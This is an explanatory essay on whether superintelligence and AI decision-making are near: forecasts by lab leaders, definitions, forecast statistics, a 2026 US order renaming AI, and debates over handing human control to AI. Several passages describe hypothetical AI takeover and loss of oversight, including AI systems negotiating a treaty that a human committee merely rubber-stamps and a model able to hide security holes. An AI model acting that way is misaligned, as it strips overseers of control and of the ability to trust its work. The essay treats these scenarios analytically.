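# Whether superintelligence and automated decision-making are near, and whether a political programme can rest on them

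## What is being claimed, and what the terms mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word in a 2014 book, when many people ignored the idea or considered it science fiction. The heads of some of the largest AI companies now use the word for something they expect to build within a few years, and they want governments to prepare.

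On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi that "early versions of true superintelligence" may be about two years off, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He added that, if OpenAI is right, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. In June 2025 he had written that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI's risks "are unfortunately going to grow from here", and argued that neither the industry nor governments are ready, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most bullish developers, with dates like 2027 and 2028, in *AI Futures Model*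 (2025).

Statements like Altman's tend to carry four claims at once:

1. A system of a certain ability will exist by a certain date.
2. That system will do most of the work that people do now.
3. It will make most of the decisions.
4. Governments should plan for all this.

As evidence for the claim about ability, Altman said that in about a year AI went from struggling with high-school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics, according to Outlook Business. On work and decisions, he described a superintelligence that would one day run a major company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists, as Kashmir Reader reported the speech. This description covers what the system could do if somebody gave it the job. It doesn't address whether a board would appoint it or whether the law would let them. On planning, Altman called for a global body comparable to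 the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026).

One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. A bank can let a mediocre program refuse loans, so decisions can pass to machines without superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 may still want an international inspectorate soon, because such bodies take decades to build. The claim about dates is more tentative than the headlines suggested. Altman said "may", "could" and "if we are right", and gave no probabilities, so it is hard to say what outcome in 2028 would prove him wrong.

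### Six terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Speakers define it so differently that the AI Futures Project has mostly abandoned the term for narrower milestones. Precise definitions are hard to write. For a survey of experts in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later regretted the word "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. A machine might meet one of these standards long before the other.

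Superintelligence lies well above that level. Bostrom's tentative definition is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The AI Futures Project tries to put a number on "greatly": the gap between the machine and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For the special case of AI research it spells out the arithmetic. Place human researchers on a bell curve and measure each one's distance *s* from the median in standard deviations. The machine qualifies when

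*s*(machine) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)].

If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the machine must be nine above it. No human has ever been that far above the median, so anyone who claims a machine has reached that level is extrapolating, despite the formula's apparent precision.

Top-expert-dominating AI, which comes a step earlier, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore automate white-collar work. The Project's test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States if it were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The test covers only remote work, so it excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

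A superhuman AI researcher needs to excel only at AI research. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the Project uses a similar test for a lesser milestone, the automated coder, which a company has reached when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Research requires more than coding because it also involves choosing which experiments are worth running and interpreting the results.

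Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn, with little human direction. The term doesn't imply any particular level of ability. Researchers who use AI to build AI are doing something much more ordinary, because they still direct the work. Altman made this distinction in 2025, when he described scientists working faster with AI and made clear that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement, Fortune explained. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents were doing research tasks that took them four to eight hours, but more than half of the successful tasks still needed a human to step in at least once, Fortune reported, and the company's researchers handed off very little high-level planning. Some researchers want to keep people in the process. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues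 that humans and AI doing research together would reach superintelligence sooner, and more safely, than AI improving itself.

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. It is the broadest of the six because it includes physical work and takes cost into account. Forecasts of it are also the most sensitive to how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the difference between the two questions hardly seems to justify a 69-year gap.

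Suppose an executive said in 2026, "We will have superintelligence by the end of 2028", and by then the company has a system that proves theorems and writes software better than anyone alive. It runs in millions of copies and handles most desk jobs about as well as an ordinary employee. But a firm it manages for a year does worse than one under a good human manager, and it cannot repair a boiler. Was the executive right?

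| Test | Does the system of 2028 pass? |
|---|---|
| Most professions at the level of a typical human (Müller and Bostrom) | Perhaps; it depends on what "most" means |
| More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside (Altman) | Yes, if one counts copies and working hours, though nobody has agreed on a unit |
| Runs a major company better than any executive (Altman) | No |
| As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (AI Futures Project) | No |
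| Better and cheaper than people at every job | No |

Two of these tests come from the same speech by the same man, and they give opposite answers.

### Handing over decisions, and handing over trust

The claim that AI will make most decisions needs more care than it usually gets, because people can hand over two different things.

A decision handoff means letting AI make decisions by itself, or in effect by itself because people approve whatever it recommends. On a small scale, a programmer does this by glancing for two seconds at each change a coding assistant suggests and then accepting it. For a large-scale example, one has to turn to fiction. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In one ending, American AI systems negotiate a treaty with their Chinese counterparts. A human committee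 is formally in charge, but it approves because the systems are by then so much more capable that objecting seems pointless.

A trust handoff means putting AI in a position where it could do serious harm if it chose to, and relying on it not to. A small firm does this when it ships code from a model that could have hidden a security hole nobody at the firm would notice. *AI 2027* describes a larger handoff, in which a company has many thousands of copies of one system design their successor while the same system helps secure the computers it runs on.

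Neither handoff implies the other. A charity's trustees may be certain that a candidate for director would never deceive them and would leave if dismissed, and still not want that person's judgement to guide the charity. Similarly, people could trust an AI system completely and still make the decisions themselves. They could also make every important decision themselves while AI systems run the servers, write the security software and train the next model. They would then have handed over trust without fully realising it.

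Neither trust handoff nor decision handoff has a sharp boundary. A company's employees could quickly ruin it if they acted together, yet few people would describe hiring them as a surrender, because law, habit and mutual suspicion hold them in check. Trust handoff is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the checks that remain. Decision handoff is also hard to identify from the outside. A rule that a human must approve each decision does little to show who is deciding. It would help more to know how often the human overrules the machine and who wrote the briefing the human read.

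### How to read a forecast

Serious forecasters spread probability over many years, and headline writers pick one date from that range. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 10% chance on an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Mid-2032 is the median forecast, the date by which Lifland thought an automated coder was as likely as not to have arrived.

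The most likely year normally falls before the median in a forecast like Lifland's, where much of the probability is concentrated in the near years and the rest is spread over a long tail. His forecast takes five years to go from 10% to 50%, and more than fifty to go from there to 90%. *AI 2027* caused much confusion on this point. Its 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman coding, but at the time Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030 and that of his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo was 2028. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median as if they were the same kind of number. The Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that it had not displayed the comparable figures prominently. The medians had also changed, and they continued to change. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median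 for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the Project's update.

For planning, the probability by a given year is often more useful than a central estimate such as the median date. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 9% chance of events getting out of control by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050. A government might reasonably care about both possibilities, and a median date doesn't show how likely either one is.

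Surveys also take a median across people. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040, with half the answers earlier and half later, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean, and no answer could be early enough to offset them. The averages exclude the seven people who answered "never" to this question and the 28 who answered "never" to the same question at 90%, which makes the group look a little more confident than it was.

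Forecasts also depend on the conditions they assume. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it, which is different from predicting what will happen. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past 2030, the overall chance of arrival by 2030 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The Project therefore does not contradict itself when it forecasts early arrival and also proposes, as Axios reported in July 2026, delaying superintelligence to 2040.

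### Superintelligence by executive order

The word "superintelligence" has had another meaning in the United States since 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, under which statutes keep their wording and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. A week earlier, Trump had complained to the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He then polled his followers on social media, and 65% of more than 50,000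 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The preamble of the order describes systems that far exceed what the founders of the field envisioned, but the order's operative definition of SI is whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a legal analysis on Mondaq, summarises the statute as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, in pursuit of human-defined objectives. The definition has no threshold of ability, so it includes spam filters and software that recommends films.

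The US executive branch now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so "superintelligence is here" became true in its vocabulary overnight, although no machine had improved. This has no bearing on whether Altman's forecast will prove correct. Trump took over what Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls an existing term of art, and the older sense survives outside government. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still used "superintelligence" for models that exceed human-level intelligence. Readers of federal documents written after September 2026 have to work out which sense the drafters meant, and it will usually be the new one.

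A legal definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislative language reflecting the abilities described in the preamble, and an assessment of whether it should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. A new definition could matter more than the change of name. According to Mondaq's analysis, many procurement rules and grant programmes use the statutory definition, so changing it could alter what contractors have to do, though Congress would have to enact the change first. The deadline was 28 November. No draft appears to have been made public by 5 December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him only to send the text to the president.

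In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon mandate use of the term "super intelligence". Neither the White House nor the commission immediately explained how. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a challenge on free-speech grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

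## The case that superintelligence is near

Other AI executives have given both earlier and later dates than Altman. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports his New Delhi speech alongside a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, that white-collar work had a year to 18 months left. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, gave dates that were far apart (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) estimates how much of OpenAI's research AI will do, and *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an interview Altman gave to a German newspaper in 2025.

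| Who and when | Claim | Falls due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI completely automates white-collar work | February to August 2027 | Angelo |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does "Nobel-level" research in several fields | January 2028 | Kahn |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence may exist | About February 2028 | Angelo |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, in tandem with its staff | March 2028 | Altman and Pachocki |
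| Altman, February 2026 | Data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everywhere else | End of 2028 | Angelo |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI | End of the decade | Kahn |
| Altman, 2025 | Models do things that people cannot | 2030 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Half of white-collar jobs disappear | January 2031 | Kahn |

The claims about jobs are bolder than the claims about ability. Amodei expects half of white-collar jobs to be lost three years after AI can do Nobel-level research, and Suleyman leaves no time for firms to adopt what the labs build. According to Angelo, Amodei spoke only of entry-level white-collar jobs in 2025. It isn't clear whether he widened the claim at Davos or later accounts left out "entry-level". The two versions differ by a large share of the workforce.

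Some of the disagreement about dates comes from different definitions. Altman told the German newspaper that once AI makes scientific discoveries humans cannot make on their own, it will start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence". That is a much lower standard than exceeding the best humans at virtually everything. Hassabis sets the strictest standard of the group, requiring all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In January he called current systems "nowhere near" it. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, and in a second talk at Davos he gave a range of five to ten years, which is later than his even odds for this decade would suggest.

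Other statements have no date. In the summer of 2026 Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, had been saying the same since January, while Hassabis said instead that we are in its foothills, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Musk also expects money to stop being relevant "at some point". Nobody could show such undated statements to be false, so they are evidence of little beyond the speaker's mood.

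Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, made the latest statement to cause alarm. "Superintelligence is arriving", he wrote on 22 November 2026, adding that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences. He also gave no date, but he gave an argument.

### The argument, step by step

Few executives set out their reasoning in full. Pieced together from what Altman, Amodei and Wang have said, it runs like this:

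1. AI's abilities have risen steadily as companies added computing power and improved their algorithms.
2. AI now does much of the labs' own research.
3. Better AI therefore shortens the wait for the next, still better AI.
4. Nothing we know of stops this process at or below human level.
5. So AI will greatly exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks within a few years.

The first step, that AI has been advancing steadily, is a solid observation and, if anything, an understatement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration in benchmark results that followed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. The companies are spending heavily to keep the trend going. Meta alone expects capital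 expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, most of it for AI, according to Lichtenberg's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026).

The second step has been partly observed. AI writes code and runs experiments at the labs, but in the summer of 2026 humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computers, according to Axios. OpenAI's own goal for March 2028 is modest. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to be doing "a significant fraction" of the research by then, alongside human researchers. Yet Altman thinks early superintelligence may exist by the previous month, and it is hard to see why a company with a superintelligence would still need people for the rest of the research. Either "early versions" of superintelligence fall well short of superintelligence itself, or the two forecasts are inconsistent.

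The third step moves from observation to inference. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) describes Amodei's mechanism as a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help to build better models. By September he was writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). His use of the term is looser than a definition that requires AI to work with little human direction. An outside estimate also suggests that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, but a speed-up today doesn't show how much each generation of AI will shorten the development of the next.

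A toy calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build each generation, and superintelligence is five generations away. If each generation cuts the time for the next by a fraction *s*, the total wait in months is

12 × [1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + (1 − *s*)³ + (1 − *s*)⁴].

With no speed-up, the wait is 60 months. It falls to 54 months if *s* is 5% and to 33 if *s* is 30%. But *s* can also be negative, because the easy improvements come first and each generation may be harder to build than the last. If AI's help doesn't make up for this and each generation takes 20% longer than the one before, the wait is 89 months. Nobody knows the value of *s* or whether it will take five generations, but anyone who is confident about 2028 is implicitly confident about both.

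The fourth step is an inference from ignorance, but it has some support. Human ability has no special status in physics, and programs passed the best human players at chess and Go and kept improving. Hassabis nevertheless doubts this step for today's designs, which he says lack several abilities, including learning continuously, learning from a few examples, and remembering over long periods. It is unclear whether more of the same work can close these gaps or whether they need a new idea, which would make the timing hard to predict.

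Wang bypasses steps two and three by arguing that AI has helped to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than that problem. He concludes that AI will "clearly" be smart enough to automate the whole of AI research (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*).

This argument wrongly assumes that a machine that can do a harder task can also do easier ones. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but for decades afterwards no computer could reliably tidy a kitchen. Wang partly concedes this, writing that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", which he regards as lesser obstacles than intelligence. Even if they are, they may take longer to overcome, since an experiment that needs a month on a large cluster of computers takes a month however clever its designer is.

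Wang's own account gives a rough idea of the delay. He dates the turning point in raw ability to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to ace the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. He thinks its hardest problems demand far more brainpower than most engineers need at work. But he describes coding as "nearly solved" only now, almost two years later, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. If the automation of AI research follows the mathematics of November 2026 after the same interval, it will arrive in late 2028. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and coding may have been unusually easy to automate because a program can be run to see if it works. Still, someone could accept Wang's premises and expect less from 2027 than he seems to.

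### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Wang was referring to the Riemann hypothesis. ETV Bharat reported in *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula predicts how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the prediction is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the formula misses by about 1,700. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis 167 years ago, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof since 2000.

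The proof followed other reported successes. During the summer, according to Axios, OpenAI briefed officials in Washington on Astra, a model that the company says had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The change has also been fast. In October 2025, 13 months before the Riemann proof, Altman credited GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, with only "very tiny things" in new science, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

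The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to which an AI model contributed, is the best evidence that superintelligence is near. Generations of brilliant people had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, so the model cannot have copied the answer. The proof also shows that AI has helped to go beyond the best human work in at least one field, which refutes the idea that AI would match competent professionals and then stall because it had no better examples to learn from.

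But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model can try an enormous number of approaches and easily discard the failures. To find out whether a new drug or a corporate strategy works, people have to wait for results from patients or the market. Hassabis drew a similar contrast at Davos, according to Digital Watch. He said AI was advancing quickly in mathematics and coding, but he expected more trouble in the natural sciences.

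The Riemann proof also does not test the ability that Hassabis considers harder, coming up with a breakthrough conjecture, because Riemann supplied this one in 1859. The proof does not show what Claude would have achieved alone either, because Alpöge, an expert, worked with it. The famous successes show AI at its best, since labs can try their models on many open problems and announce the ones they solve. That is a good way to do mathematics, but an employer who wants to replace an accountant also needs to know how the system performs at its worst.

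The proof is an intellectual triumph, but it does not yet do much for anyone except mathematicians. According to ETV Bharat, Musk described its main use so far as removing the "if" from theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis is true. The proof also doesn't show that an AI could run a hospital.

### Who would make the decisions

The executives' statements about AI decision-making are harder to reconcile than the dates they predict. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman how long it would be before AI ran 85% of a significant division of OpenAI. Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years". When Cowen suggested that AI might run only parts of the company, Altman said he meant all of it, and that it would be a failure on his part if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He imagined staying on as the company's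 public face while the AI worked out what to do.

Altman expected people to be the obstacle to automated decision-making. He told Conversations with Tyler that we trust other people more than machines, even when this is irrational, so society might take much longer to become comfortable with AI decisions than AI takes to become good at them. Cowen had once expected billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI within a year, but he had extended his estimate to two and a half years because he had become more pessimistic about the humans.

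By June 2026 the tone had changed, and Altman and Pachocki wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", calling it unfulfilling and dangerous. They wanted people to keep deciding what is worth doing. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) reports that Altman wrote in early November that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". Later that month, at a *New York Times* conference, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

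This may contradict what Altman told Cowen in 2025. Part of that interview was a forecast, since he said that an AI would "clearly" be able to run OpenAI better than him someday, and people can forecast something they oppose, as they do with wars. But he also asked how to accelerate it and called such changes good for society, so he was also expressing what he wanted.

A better defence is that Altman was talking about different things. An AI chief executive would answer to a board of humans who could dismiss it, whereas a society that had handed over its future would have no such board. The distinction is real, but it weakens as the number of AI executives grows. If most large companies appointed one because their competitors had, and governments followed, the result would look a lot like the gradual handover he now rejects, without anyone having voted for it. Altman seems to see the problem.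 At the same conference, he said that companies must account for competitive pressure and for accidental as well as deliberate transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

So Altman has probably changed his mind to some extent, and his latest proposal is further evidence of this. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits would rise as safety measures improved. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of one in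 ten every time, its perplexity would be 10, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity is precise, but it doesn't directly measure how much authority anyone has given the model.

Amodei has faced more hostile scrutiny over the same question. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mills cited Amodei, who had said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 had imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to humans. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that in many cases humans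 should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro, he argued that the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The car example supports him, because the passenger still picks the destination even though the car makes thousands of decisions about steering and braking. An AI that leads a laboratory is a weaker example, because it chooses what to study. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. That goes too far if it rests on the essay alone, because the essay describes a possible economy without recommending it. The remark about life-critical cases is a recommendation,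 but a narrow one.

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that they "don't always think it's good". Musk also expects it, and has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". Wang rejects both the handover and the fatalism behind it, and calls it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable. Amodei, for example, described humanity's passage through powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

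### Whether the claims are marketing

All these executives sell AI or need investors to fund it, which is a reason to suspect them of exaggerating. Even their warnings could serve as advertising, because a product that might escape human control must be powerful. Critics of Wang noted that his post committed Meta to very little. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so, according to Common Dreams. Wang replied to the general backlash by citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" when they talk about human control.

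The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people with no AI company to promote expect much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, recently warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and he has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Neither figure is a date for superintelligence, so his statements support the executives' urgency more than their predicted dates.

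Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and worked at OpenAI until 2021. In November 2026, according to thezvi, he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Around the same time, Eli Lifland, whose nonprofit sells no AI, moved his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Singh reported. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to work on independent evaluations.

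Since these people expect early dates, the dates are unlikely to be only a sales pitch, but they may still be wrong. Many of these forecasters read the same reports, know one another and rely on what the labs disclose, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasters. A single outside assessment of Anthropic strongly influenced Lifland's change of mind. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, worries that some people have overreacted and now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

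## The case that superintelligence is further off, or the wrong idea

People doubt the early dates for different reasons. Some think today's methods lack an ability that human-level intelligence requires. Others expect AI to become extremely capable, but think it will take decades to change how people work and that people can stay in control of it. Still others think superintelligence is a confused idea, and that it therefore makes little sense to ask when it will arrive. A breakthrough in machine learning would answer the first objection, but not the objection that institutions such as hospitals and law firms are slow to change.

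### A missing ability

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computer science's top prize, for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Kahn reported that at Davos in January 2026, LeCun said large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind all the leading AI products, will never reach humanlike intelligence. LeCun thinks they have done well "because language is easy", whereas the physical world is hard. In his view, they lack a world model, the ability to predict what is likely to happen next and connect causes with effects. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee through a crowd knows roughly what will happen if a child runs past, and can plan a route without having to learn from a spill first. LeCun thinks all planning works this way. He pointed out that systems able to pass the bar exam have not given us domestic robots.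 His company hopes to learn world models from video.

LeCun's "never" has no deadline, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute it. But he also said he could not imagine agentic systems, which act by themselves over many steps, without the ability to predict the consequences of their actions. Agents have since done a great deal, and OpenAI's solved the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Either LLMs have picked up some ability to predict consequences, at least in mathematics and code, or agents can do without it there. Both possibilities weaken his claim about agents but leave his claim about robots unaffected. In November 2026 the AI researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by the following year, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The gap LeCun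 describes therefore matters a lot for the full automation of labour, but much less for a superhuman AI researcher, which does not need to do physical work.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to get agents that really work. His estimate was intuitive and did not come from a forecasting model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he drew on 15 years of experience with predictions and averaged things out.

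His years with cars help explain the feeling. A car that drives well on a demonstration route may need many more years of work before it drives safely everywhere, and office work has a similar problem. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will look the same in a short demonstration as one that does so 99.9% of the time, but the first will finish 37% of such jobs and the second 90%.

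But an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes doesn't have to get every step right. Errors are easiest to catch in code and mathematics, where Karpathy's estimate of a decade already looks much too long. The estimate could still be right for an agent that could do any office job, and Karpathy may have meant something like that. Mowshowitz, who thought a decade "seems like an eternity", suspected that Karpathy's idea of an agent was really AGI.

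Patel's own, more specific objection, written for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) in June 2025, was that an LLM loses whatever it has picked up when a session ends. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to make LLMs useful in producing the show. He rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts and picking clips, and they did not improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things about their work and his audience. He compared working with LLMs to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. He gave even odds that AI could do a small firm's taxes end to end by 2028, and that it could learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032.

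Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the gap is one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting. AI can do this too. It is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but it is improving at both. An *AI 2027* author answered that automated coders would speed up research so much that an innovation one might expect in 2032 could arrive within the year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that when Patel raised the issue in February 2026, Amodei thought the difference from human learning probably didn't matter.

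Patel had already rejected the idea that automated researchers would fill the gap. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he found it "super implausible" that systems without the basic learning abilities of children would work out how to build AGI, a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also noted that the labs were training models in particular office skills, such as making slides, which they would hardly need to do if they expected to have systems soon that could learn such skills on the job.

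Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics persuaded him, in particular the fact that AI solved a famous problem without being able to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel argues that these failings matter less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, and value many proofs for the ideas they contain. A lab wants whatever makes training more efficient, whether or not anyone knows why it works. Trying one combination of known ideas after another adds little to mathematics, but could therefore help a lab a great deal. His example is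 the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

AI still lacks the ability that Patel said it lacked in 2025. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he grants that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He has changed his mind only about whether an AI without this ability can discover how to gain it.

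That depends largely on whether researchers, human or automated, can measure progress towards the cure. Patel offers several measures: how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a system cannot game. Wu's objection seems strong for learning on the job, because six months of editing for one podcast has no answer key, and a test short enough to run thousands of times would probably measure something else.

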